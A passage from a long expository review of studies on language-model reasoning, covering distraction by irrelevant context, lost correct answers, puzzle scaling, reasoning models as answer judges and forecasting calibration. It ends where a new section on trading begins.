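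In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) examined distraction on a larger scale. They added irrelevant material to prompts from 11 existing datasets, which cover tasks such as answering questions from documents, maths, science and tool use. The added material was a random document, an unrelated chat or a "hard negative", a passage that resembles the question but does not help to answer it.

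Hard negatives usually lowered scores the most. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell by 38%, and that of a small model trained on R1's traces fell by 81%. These averages are harmonic means, which give great weight to the lowest scores, so the small model's drop from 10.2 to 0.8 on one customer-service task had a large effect on its average. With arithmetic means, the falls are about 29% and 45%. The drops also varied widely between tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 84.0 to 33.0 on questions that required combining several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on the 2025 AIME.

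Lee and colleagues report that accuracy in these noisy conditions declined as traces got longer. A misleading passage can both lengthen a trace and cause a wrong answer, so this pattern alone does not show that the extra tokens caused the errors. Training helped somewhat. With hard negatives, a 4-billion-weight Qwen model's score rose from 24.6 to 31.5 when it was rewarded for correct answers, and to 33.4 when it was also rewarded for picking out the useful information.

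Results for factual questions depend on the model. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compared reasoning levels within each model and counted hallucinations, meaning false statements given as fact. More reasoning reduced hallucinations in Grok-3 mini and one small model trained on R1's traces, but increased them in GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and an open OpenAI model. A model can also hallucinate less by declining to answer, so a lower count does not necessarily mean it recalled more facts.

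### Right answers found and then lost

A model that keeps writing after it reaches the right answer may keep that answer or lose it. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, call the first case verbose overthinking and the second harmful overthinking. To tell them apart, they split each finished trace at its line breaks and made the model answer from every partial trace, including an empty one. They prompted each answer by adding a sentence, written in the model's voice, saying that the model had suddenly found the answer.

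They used six benchmarks to test models that work with images, and GPQA and the 2025 AIME to test two language models, Qwen3 and InternS1. On about 10% of the image questions, the models reached the right answer but then ended with a wrong one. The table shows the language models' accuracy. Its last column shows what their accuracy would be if someone with the answer key stopped each trace as soon as it yielded the right answer.

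| Model and test | Direct answer | Full trace | Ideal stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% |

The rate of harmful overthinking is defined as the gap between the last two columns. It is 20% to 22% on GPQA and 33% on the AIME. Full traces still scored far higher than direct answers in all four rows.

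The ideal stopping point makes the models look more capable than they are, because it counts a question as solved if the right answer comes up even once. GPQA questions have four options, so a random guess is right 25% of the time, but five independent guesses will include the right option 1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 76% of the time. Qwen3's traces on GPQA averaged 125 steps, and each step offered another chance. Of the questions that Qwen3 finally got wrong, half had yielded the right option at some point. Successive answers are far from independent, but it would not take many real changes of answer to produce this result. Two independent guesses would include the right option 44% of the time, and three would include it 58% of the time.

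Caldarella and colleagues reply with evidence from free-form questions, which offer no list of options. If luck explained the lost answers, fewer should be lost on these questions. But in the image tests, harmful overthinking affected 24% of solved free-form questions and 11% of multiple-choice ones. The AIME results also count against luck, since the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and are hard to guess.

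This is good evidence that models sometimes abandon answers they had worked out rather than guessed, but it does not show that all the losses are of this kind. Free-form and multiple-choice questions can differ in difficulty as well as format, and Qwen3's AIME traces averaged 372 steps, which gives the model many chances to reach the right number by luck.

The researchers also found that about 100 steps after a model first reached a correct answer, the chance that its answer was still correct had fallen to about 20%. This figure probably exaggerates the decline, because only long traces have that many steps, and models write those mostly on questions they find hard.

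A practical rule for when to stop reasoning can't depend on the correct answer. Caldarella and colleagues tried stopping the image models once their answer had stayed the same for several steps. Stopping after five unchanged steps cut the average trace from 17.2 steps to 8.9 and accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. Stopping after two cut them to 5.1 steps and 63.2%. Much of the text the rule removed was therefore redundant, but some had been useful.

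Another model classified 4,842 of the lost answers by cause of error. Misread images and faulty logic were the main causes, and calculation errors were less common. In one case, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web. It later changed its answer to herring, although according to its own explanation herring would increase.

### Puzzles of increasing size

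In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely publicised study from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) varied difficulty directly by giving models four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The other two involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

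They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning on and off, and R1 with V3, allowing up to 64,000 tokens. The results fell into three zones:

- On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens.
- On medium puzzles, the reasoning models pulled ahead.
- On large puzzles, accuracy fell to zero for both.

In their traces for small puzzles, reasoning models often found the solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, the right solution tended to come late. Near the point of collapse, the models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle did not help. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on reasoning models. But they did not force the models to continue on the large puzzles, so the experiment does not show whether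 longer traces would have helped.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, argued that the design of the tests explained the failures. The river-crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the study counted models as failing when they didn't solve it. The Tower of Hanoi requires very long answers, and models sometimes stopped and wrote that they were doing so to avoid excessive length. When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded.

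The objection about the boat is correct but does not explain every failure, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves. The objection about length is weaker, because 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks at about 10 tokens per move, and Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed before nine disks. The program test involved few trials, and it shows that a model knows a textbook method, not that it can carry out thousands of moves.

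Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, checked both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model succeeded on solvable river crossings with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. For the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, as they often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

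Accumulated errors may help explain the collapse. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would complete the 255 moves for 8 disks about 77% of the time, the 1,023 moves for 10 disks 36% of the time, and the 4,095 moves for 12 disks less than 2% of the time. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. Accuracy therefore drops sharply even though the model is equally reliable at every move.

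*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reported results that fit this account. Models had to write the first moves of a 10-disk puzzle in which random labels replaced the usual numbering, so that they could not recite a memorised solution. Accuracy declined with the number of moves, as expected from small random errors. Such errors do not explain everything in Apple's data, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10. The failures also still matter, because a user who needs all 1,023 moves gets a wrong answer whatever the cause.

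Later models can handle larger puzzles. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine puzzles, each with at least five levels of difficulty. On the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth level. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems up to the sixth level, while most of the others failed from the third level on. But every model failed the fifth level of a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs, and success on one puzzle did not predict success on another.

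Utsho and colleagues argue that real step-by-step reasoning would decline gradually, so a sudden collapse suggests that the models rely on shallow rules of thumb. The arithmetic above undermines this argument, because a model that follows the right method but occasionally slips would also collapse suddenly.

Failure on a long puzzle also proved to be a poor predictor of how reasoning models would perform on other tasks. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts Apple's study with the gold medals that reasoning models later won at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and with a famous open problem that an OpenAI model solved in a single attempt in May 2026. Such problems depend more on finding the right idea than on carrying out thousands of routine moves without error. A model can write a program to carry out the routine moves.

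## Trials of reasoning models as judges of other answers

An LLM judge is a language model that grades or compares other models' answers. Developers use judges to rank chatbots and to provide the reward in training when no fixed rule can grade an answer. The prompt usually contains a question, two answers labelled A and B, and instructions on what makes an answer good. The judge ends its response with the letter of the answer it prefers, and researchers compare it with a reference label, which may come from human readers or from a rule that marked one answer right and the other wrong. Many trials therefore test judges on tasks that can be checked, although developers often want to use them on questions that can't be.

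### Benchmarks for judges

*RewardBench* (2024) is a widely used set of labelled pairs with four parts. Chat contains ordinary requests, and Chat Hard trickier ones, including pairs designed to mislead the judge. In Safety, the better response is sometimes a refusal and sometimes an answer to a request that only sounds dangerous. Reasoning contains maths solutions and programs, with and without errors. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the best judge models, higher scores on RewardBench's 2,985 prompts went with worse results when developers used the models for training.

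*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, and models score about 20 points lower on it. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), it has 1,865 cases, most with one good answer and three bad ones.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* from pairs of answers meant to differ in correctness but not in style. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times, kept the questions it got right only some of the time, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. The benchmark has 350 pairs: 154 on college-level knowledge, 98 on reasoning puzzles, 56 on maths and 42 on code. *J4R* (2025) objects that the pairs cover only a few of the tasks that call for reasoning.

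Many judges favour an answer because of its position, so Tan and colleagues show each pair of answers in both orders and give no credit for conflicting verdicts. A judge that guessed at random would score 25%, and one that always chose the first answer would score zero. This helps explain why some of the judges they tested scored far below 50%.

### From solving problems to judging answers

Developers train most reasoning models to solve problems, not to judge answers, but on JudgeBench the training seems to help with judging too. With the same prompt, GPT-4o's judgements matched the labels on 56.6% of pairs, R1's on 73.1% and o1-preview's on 75.4%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4o, because every pair comes from a question that is hard for GPT-4o.

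Tests of o3-mini avoid this problem, since Tan and colleagues ran the same model at three effort settings:

| Effort | Knowledge | Puzzles | Maths | Code | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 63.0% | 69.4% | 83.9% | 83.3% | 70.6% |
| Medium | 62.3% | 86.7% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 76.6% |
| High | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 80.9% |

More reasoning effort helped most on puzzles and code. The gain was seven pairs out of 154 on knowledge and two out of 56 on maths.

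Tan and colleagues also had four ordinary models solve the questions themselves. For three of them, overall accuracy at judging was within two points of accuracy at solving. All four were more accurate at judging than at solving in maths, but less accurate in code. The overall match is not surprising, because the prompt tells the judge to write its own answer before it compares the two given answers.

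### One model with reasoning on and off

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. Users can switch reasoning on or off in these models, so the same weights produced both sets of verdicts. The researchers also tried to improve the judges without reasoning. They added labelled examples to the prompt, a rubric (a list of criteria), or a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are the results for the largest model, with compute relative to the plain prompt:

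| Method | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| Seven examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| Reasoning on | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 89.7% | 1.8 |

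Reasoning gave the highest average for less than twice the compute. Using the seven examples took much more compute because the judge reads all of them before every verdict. Combining several direct verdicts tripled the compute and raised the average by less than a point. Reference answers gave the second-highest average, four points below reasoning, but the compute figure for them presumably excludes what Claude used to write them.

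The rubric did best on safety, both for this model and for the 1.7-billion-weight model. Jayarao and colleagues explain that safety verdicts depend on a policy. The rubric states that policy, and without it a judge has to guess the policy, however long it reasons. Reasoning raised the smallest model's scores by 19 points on both Chat and Reasoning, but its scores on Chat Hard and Safety stayed below 50%.

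The researchers then tried to sway the 4-billion-weight judge with details that should not matter. They swapped the order of the answers, had another model pad the worse answer with extra words, claimed that 90% of people preferred one answer, or attributed an answer to ChatGPT or a human expert. The verdict stayed the same more often with reasoning on for every type of change. Consistency rose from 83% to 91% when the order changed, and from 74% to 83% with padding. Within Chat Hard, however, labels naming the source of an answer swayed the judge slightly more with reasoning than without it.

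Part of this improvement probably comes from higher accuracy, since a judge that has worked out which answer is right is harder to sway. A judge can also repeat the same wrong verdict, so consistent verdicts aren't necessarily correct.

The benefit extended to other languages. On a sample from a multilingual version of RewardBench, average accuracy rose from 75.6% to 84.5%. Accuracy rose by 20 points on the Reasoning category but did not improve on Chat.

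### Where reasoning adds little

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, are more cautious about similar models. They tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights on JudgeBench and both versions of RewardBench. Reasoning improved verdicts mostly in maths and code, which is also where it helps most when models solve problems. On safety and knowledge it helped only a little, and sometimes made the verdicts worse.

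Across all the test data, reasoning raised accuracy by 8.3 points for the smallest model, 4.5 for the middle one and 5.7 for the largest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models have less to gain because their verdicts without reasoning are already better. But the largest model gained more than the middle one, and the three models tested by Jayarao and colleagues all gained about 10 points. In larger models, these gains shifted from the easy chat questions to the hard ones.

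The two teams also give different figures for how much more computation reasoning takes. For the 4-billion-weight model, reasoning took 1.8 times the compute in one study and 6.25 times the tokens in the other. Much of the gap may come from what they counted. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 tokens, then writes 100 tokens without reasoning or 900 with it. With reasoning, it writes nine times as many tokens, but the total it processes rises only 1.7 times, from 1,100 to 1,900. The larger ratio is more relevant to a user who pays mainly for written tokens.

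In Zhang and colleagues' study, the prompt for the "non-reasoning" judge asked for a short explanation before the verdict. Their results therefore compare a long reasoning trace with a short one, and the difference may be smaller than it would be against a verdict with no explanation.

Zhang and colleagues describe three patterns from individual cases. The first is that reasoning helps when the judge has to verify something. In one maths problem, the judge had to find the number of factors of 7 in 50!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7, and one of them, 49, contains two factors of 7, so the total is 8. The non-reasoning judge chose a wrong answer because it came with a more detailed explanation. The reasoning judge did the calculation and chose the right answer.

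A judge model does not need to reason when the difference between two answers is obvious. The judges with and without reasoning both rejected an answer that attributed the red colour of Mars to copper oxide instead of iron oxide.

The third pattern is that reasoning hurts when it brings in irrelevant considerations. In the example, a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration, the reasoning judge criticised the right answer for not explaining the choice of tuning fork. But it also judged a different option to be correct, so the error may have come from missing knowledge. The non-reasoning judge reached the right verdict partly because it preferred the more detailed answer, and the same preference led it to the wrong verdict on the maths problem.

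### Deciding when a judge should reason

If reasoning helps on only some pairs, a router can save money by choosing the mode for each pair before the judge starts. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to do this from a numerical summary of the question and the two answers. Let *a* be 1 if the router turns reasoning on and 0 if it does not. The reward *r* is 1 if the resulting verdict is correct and 0 otherwise, and *c* is the cost, with a non-reasoning verdict costing 1. The router should

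maximise the average of *r*, while keeping the average of *c* at or below a budget *C*.

If reasoning always cost 6 and the budget were 3, the router could use it on 40% of pairs, because 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 3. It should choose the pairs on which reasoning adds most. When costs also differ between pairs, the solution works like a price λ on each unit of cost. Apart from some randomness that the researchers add to stabilise training, the router turns reasoning on when

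(chance of a correct verdict with reasoning − chance without) > λ × (extra cost).

Suppose reasoning would raise the chance of a correct judgement from 70% to 90% on a maths pair, using 8 extra units of compute, and from 95% to 96% on a chat pair, using 3. The gain per unit is 2.5 percentage points on the maths pair and 0.33 on the chat pair. If λ is set at one point per unit, the router uses reasoning only for the maths pair. Training raises λ when the router exceeds its compute budget and lowers it when the router uses less than its budget.

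The mix of questions may change once the router is in use. To prepare it for an unfavourable mix, Zhang and colleagues give extra weight in training to examples on which the router does badly. They call this version RACER.

In a test with two judges based on Llama 8B, the ordinary judge was right 67.3% of the time and the reasoning judge 79.9%, at 4.1 times the cost. RACER, a router that chooses which pairs of answers to send to the reasoning judge, reached 80.4% at 2.5 times the ordinary judge's cost. A router that chose the pairs at random reached 75.0% at 2.9 times the cost. RACER can slightly beat a judge that always reasons because it avoids reasoning on some of the pairs where reasoning makes the judgement worse.

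When Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3 models whether they needed to reason about a pair of answers, the models said yes more than 99% of the time, so asking them was not a useful way to decide which pairs needed reasoning.

### More and less reasoning in proof grading

Jayarao and Zhang compare reasoning with little or no reasoning, but a user may also have to decide how much reasoning to pay for. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) gives an example from olympiad mathematics. The judge reads a problem, a correct reference solution and a proof written by a model, then grades the proof out of 7, with 6 or 7 counting as a pass. Human experts had already graded every proof, and the main measure is how often the judge agrees with them on pass or fail.

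Grayzel ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 proofs at two settings:

| Setting | Reasoning tokens per proof | Cost of 200 gradings | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | about 2,400 | $7.07 | 84.0% |
| High | about 10,400 | $28.61 | 84.0% |

The extra reasoning cost $21.54 and did not increase agreement. Ten verdicts changed, five for the better and five for the worse. With so few changes, the true difference is unlikely to be much more than three percentage points either way.

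By contrast, GPT-OSS-120B's agreement on another 200 proofs rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest setting. Most proofs in the collection fail, and a judge that failed every proof in this sample would have scored 68.5%, only slightly below the model's score at minimal effort. Gemini's default setting already included a good deal of reasoning, so both results fit a curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens.

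The reference solution probably also reduced the need for reasoning, because the judge could compare the proof with it instead of solving the problem. Grayzel points to another study in which judges had no reference solution and cheap models trailed the best ones by about 10% in accuracy, whereas here the cheap models kept up. GPT-OSS-120B graded 200 proofs for $0.32, even at its highest reasoning effort.

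Extra tokens were also used to grade each proof several times. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts 85.1% of the time on average over four runs at the highest effort. A majority vote over three runs was no better, at 84.7%, but passing a proof only if all three runs passed it raised agreement to 88.8%. The model's usual mistake was to pass bad proofs, and the stricter rule rejected those that only one or two runs had passed.

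### Training a judge to reason

The judges so far learned to reason on other tasks. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, used reinforcement learning to train models with 3 and 7 billion weights specifically as judges. The model reasons about two answers and then gives each a score from 1 to 10. The training data contain reference scores from GPT-4, and the reward has four parts:

- 1 point for the correct format
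- 2 points for ranking the answers as the reference does, or −1.5 for failing to
- 1 point for matching both scores exactly, or 0.6 if the ranking is right and the scores are off by at most 2 in total
- 0.2 points if the ranking is right and the gap between the scores is at least as wide as in the reference

Suppose the reference scores are 8 and 5. A judge that gives 7 and 5 gets a reward of 1 + 2 + 0.6 = 3.6, while one that gives 5 and 6 gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. As in the training of R1, the reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is sound.

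Chen and colleagues tested the result on about 1,000 comparisons that people had labelled. They emphasise F1, which combines how often a judge's verdicts of a given kind are right with the share of such cases it finds. The larger judge scored 75.1, the same starting model trained by imitation scored 68.0, and the much bigger R1 scored 72.5. However, R1 agreed with the labels slightly more often, at 78.7% compared with 78.3% for the larger judge. Its lead over the imitation-trained model was greatest for kinds of question that more often require reasoning, but that trend rests on only five categories, and the two models differ in training method as well as in how they reason.

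The researchers also tried adding a reward bonus of 0.2 for any trace longer than 120 tokens. Agreement did not change and F1 fell to 71.3. The bonus was small and the threshold low, so the result is weak evidence about very long traces, but it does not support rewarding a judge for length itself.

### Judges that read another model's reasoning

Reasoning models produce a reasoning trace along with their answer, and showing the trace to a judge might help it find mistakes. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested this with answers from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Each judge decided whether an answer was correct, first without the trace and then with it.

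Only 23.2% of the answers to a set of factual questions were right. The same Qwen3 model, acting as judge, accepted 57.8% of all the answers without the reasoning trace and 88.0% with it, and its agreement with the answer key fell from 58.2% to 33.2%. Among stronger judges, agreement rose from 75.8% to 84.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 63.4% to 76.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1, but stayed at 74.0% for GPT-4o.

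Seeing the reasoning traces behind answers can also make a reasoning judge agree less often with the answer key. GLM-4-Z1-32B, the reasoning version of an open Chinese model, agreed with the key 79.4% of the time when it saw only the answers, compared with 52.0% for the ordinary version. The reasoning version's agreement fell to 52.8% when it also saw the traces.

Tu and colleagues think weak judges are misled because a trace can be coherent even when it starts from an error. In one case, the Qwen3 model placed a Green Day song on the wrong album and then wrote a plausible story about who appears in the video. To test this explanation, the researchers made traces less fluent by inserting true but irrelevant facts. Nearly all the judges then rejected more answers, and they rejected still more when the inserted facts were false, so both fluency and accuracy affected the verdicts.

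The trace could also make strong judges reject too many correct answers. On questions that require combining several facts, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly rejected 10.0% of all answers without the trace and 18.2% with it, and its overall agreement fell slightly.

On school maths, weak judges' agreement rose a great deal with the traces. The Qwen3 judge's rose from 75.2% to 94.6%, but a judge that accepted every answer would have done almost as well, because 94.0% of the answers were correct. With the traces, the Qwen3 judge accepted 99.0% of them.

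### Scores that lose their shades

When a model judges an answer on a scale from 1 to 9, it assigns a probability to each number before writing a score, and software can read those probabilities instead of taking only the written score. Suppose the first answer has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, while the second has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 5. The two answers tie on their most likely score, 7, but the first has the higher average, 7.4 to 6.2.

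Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that chain of thought removes much of the information in a judge's probability distribution over scores. After writing its reasoning, a judge puts most of the probability on the score that reasoning leads to. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time, the standard deviation of its scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.103 without chain of thought and 0.039 with it.

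Judges that used the average score did better without chain of thought in 30 of 40 comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.3% on RewardBench without it and 72.7% with it, while the difference for GPT-4o was under one percentage point. The result did not hold for judges that named the better of two answers, where chain of thought helped the smaller models, in one case raising accuracy from 33.4% to 75.4%. The judges were ordinary models that gave brief explanations, so the size of the effect may differ in models trained to reason. Averaging the scores from several traces might recover some of the spread in scores that is lost with chain of thought, but it would take several times as much compute.

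Extreme scores are a particular problem when false alarms must be rare. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) studied models that flag unsafe text or unsupported answers in *Reasoning's Razor*, and found that reasoning generally raised their overall accuracy. With reasoning on, a Llama model trained for safety checks caught 76.9% of unsafe texts but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. At those rates, if the model checked 10,000 safe messages and 100 unsafe ones, it would catch about 77 of the unsafe ones and raise 1,530 false alarms.

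The service can reduce false alarms by flagging only messages with a higher probability of being unsafe. When the cut-off was set to flag at most 1% of safe texts, the model caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it. In the example, the service would catch 40 unsafe messages without reasoning and about 14 with it, with up to 100 false alarms in either case.

Chegini and colleagues traced the loss to overconfidence. They stopped the reasoning after each token and recorded the model's current probability that the message was unsafe. For one harmless message, this probability rose from 9% at the start to 99% by the end. No cut-off can separate wrong verdicts from right ones when many of the wrong ones are just as confident.

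Reasoning helped, however, on a set of questions about Covid-19, where QwQ 32B rarely raised false alarms when it reasoned. At the 1% limit, it caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without. On other data, telling the model to flag a text only if it was at least 90% certain recovered part of the loss. The most dependable remedy was to run the model with and without reasoning and average the two probabilities. In tests on unsupported answers, this roughly matched or beat the better of the two modes, and it caught 79.2% on the Covid-19 questions.

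## Trials on forecasts, estimates and stated confidence

The overconfidence that Chegini and colleagues found in safety checks is a bigger problem when the answer is itself a probability. Someone who asks a model about an election in three months wants to know how likely each candidate is to win. Nobody can check the forecast when the model gives it, and a single result is little evidence of whether it was sound. The usual training on checkable answers gives models no direct practice at this, since it rewards right answers rather than well-judged probabilities.

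### How to score a probability

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *pᵢ* is the probability given to event *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

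Suppose three people forecast the same ten events, and six of the events happen:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% for all ten | 0.28 |
| Ben | 60% for all ten | 0.24 |
| Carla | 80% for five events, of which four happen, and 40% for the other five, of which two happen | 0.20 |

Anna is overconfident and does worse than someone who says 50% every time. Ben and Carla are both well calibrated, meaning events happen about as often as they predict. Carla scores better than Ben because she also separates likely events from unlikely ones.

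To measure calibration alone, researchers often use the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The error is 0.20 for Anna and 0 for Ben and Carla. The same measures work for ordinary questions if the model states how likely its answer is to be correct.

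### Forecasting the news

In *FUTURESIM*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 to models whose training data ended earlier. They wrote 330 questions based on Al Jazeera articles, such as who would be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister. On each simulated day, a model could search the articles published so far and revise its forecasts. It had to come up with its own answers, at most five per question, and give each a probability.

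They used a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. It equals 1 minus the sum of the squared errors, so a model gets 1 for certainty in the right answer, 0 for making no forecast, and −1 for certainty in a wrong answer. In their example, the Seattle Seahawks win the Super Bowl. A forecast of 55% for the Seahawks and 25% and 10% for two other teams scores 0.725. A forecast that gives another team 55% and the Seahawks only 15% can score −0.075, worse than making no forecast, even though it includes the Seahawks.

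The researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at all five of its effort settings. Its accuracy and score both improved with effort up to "high", and the setting above that added nothing. With no reasoning, its score was far below zero, but its accuracy was not nearly as bad, so the model often picked reasonable favourites but put too much probability on the wrong ones. Traces from open models and summaries from closed ones show the models using many tokens to decide on a probability.

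However, GPT-5.5 also searched and used other tools much more at high effort, so part of the gain may have come from the extra information. Other trials in the same study suggest that information matters a lot. When the model forecast each question one day before the answer came out, it was twice as accurate if it could search freely as it was with a single search. In another trial, the researchers stopped adding new articles after the first day, and final accuracy fell from 24.8% to 17.9%. The model still kept revising its forecasts, grew increasingly confident without new evidence, and ended with a negative score.

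GPT-5.5 was the best model tested, but it was still overconfident at the highest effort. It gave 27% of its wrong final answers a probability of at least 50%.

In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), Cao, Du and colleagues argue that models usually collect evidence, discuss it in prose and then attach a probability without deriving it. Their method, AuditForecast, makes the model start with a base probability from a simple quantitative model, such as the past volatility of a share price. The model then assigns a multiplier to each further piece of evidence, and a formula applies the multipliers to the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the base probability. If the base probability is 20%, the odds are 0.25. Two pieces of evidence with multipliers of 2 and 1.5 raise the odds to 0.75, a probability of about 43%.

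One experiment varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4 on 90 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. An ordinary search agent did much worse at low effort than at medium or high. With AuditForecast, the scores stayed fairly stable and were better at every setting than those of the probabilities implied by Polymarket's prices. A model that follows a good procedure may need less reasoning to work out how to approach the question. Here too, the number of searches changed along with the effort.

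Ninety questions are enough to detect only large differences. Suppose the gap in squared error between two settings varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15. The average gap then has a standard error of 0.15/√90 ≈ 0.016. AuditForecast's advantage over the ordinary agent on the full set of Polymarket questions was smaller than that, at 0.011 (Brier scores of 0.123 and 0.134). The questions also aren't independent, since one piece of news can move many share prices at once. On one day in April, news of a ceasefire with Iran drove most of a broad rally, and the model had included it in only about half of its share forecasts.

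### Estimating with a margin of error

Estimates of existing quantities are easier to score because the true value is already on record. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked models 400 questions about personality, health, and jobs and pay, such as what percentage of Germans are extremely high in conscientiousness. The researchers calculated the answers from raw data and chose figures that do not appear word for word in published sources. Each model gave a best estimate and a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time.

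All the models were badly overconfident. Their intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort setting. Across the nine reasoning models, more effort made the intervals wider but did not significantly increase how often they contained the true value. The size of the errors also showed no overall trend with effort (the correlation between effort and absolute error was −0.013). Differences between models were much larger. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

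The overall result combines models that behaved differently, and some of them often gave no usable answer:

| Model | No usable answer, low effort | No usable answer, high effort | Median error, low effort | Median error, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 88.8% | 0% | 5.9% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.5% | 0% | 15.9% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.8% | 13.2% | 70.6% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 23.6% | 22.9% |

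DeepSeek-Reasoner answered far fewer questions at low effort than at high effort, so the comparison that makes it seem four times worse with more reasoning is unfair. With the low budget of 2,000 tokens, it usually ran out before it could answer, and completed only about 45 of the 400 questions. Hobor and colleagues explain that these were mostly easier ones. At high effort it answered all 400, including the hard ones. Gemini 3 Pro shows the same effect on a smaller scale. A fair comparison would use only the questions that a model answered at both settings.

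The overall test includes these distorted comparisons, so it could miss a modest benefit. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 70.6% at low effort to 39.0% at medium effort, but high effort brought little further improvement. The two smaller GPT-5 models also had lower median errors at each higher setting, while the Claude models showed no consistent gain. These results are good evidence that extra effort does not help every model, but weaker evidence that it has no effect on average.

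More reasoning effort often failed to help, possibly because the models lacked facts that reasoning cannot supply. On one set of health questions, their median estimate was 18%, while the median true value was 40%. They seem to have given low estimates when they lacked the relevant facts.

A statistical correction called conformal prediction worked much better than extra reasoning effort. The researchers used 30% of the questions to measure how far the true values lay from each model's estimates, relative to the width of its intervals, and used the results to widen the intervals on the remaining questions. In most cases, the corrected intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. The method needs a stock of similar questions with known answers, which a user may not have.

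### Trading decisions

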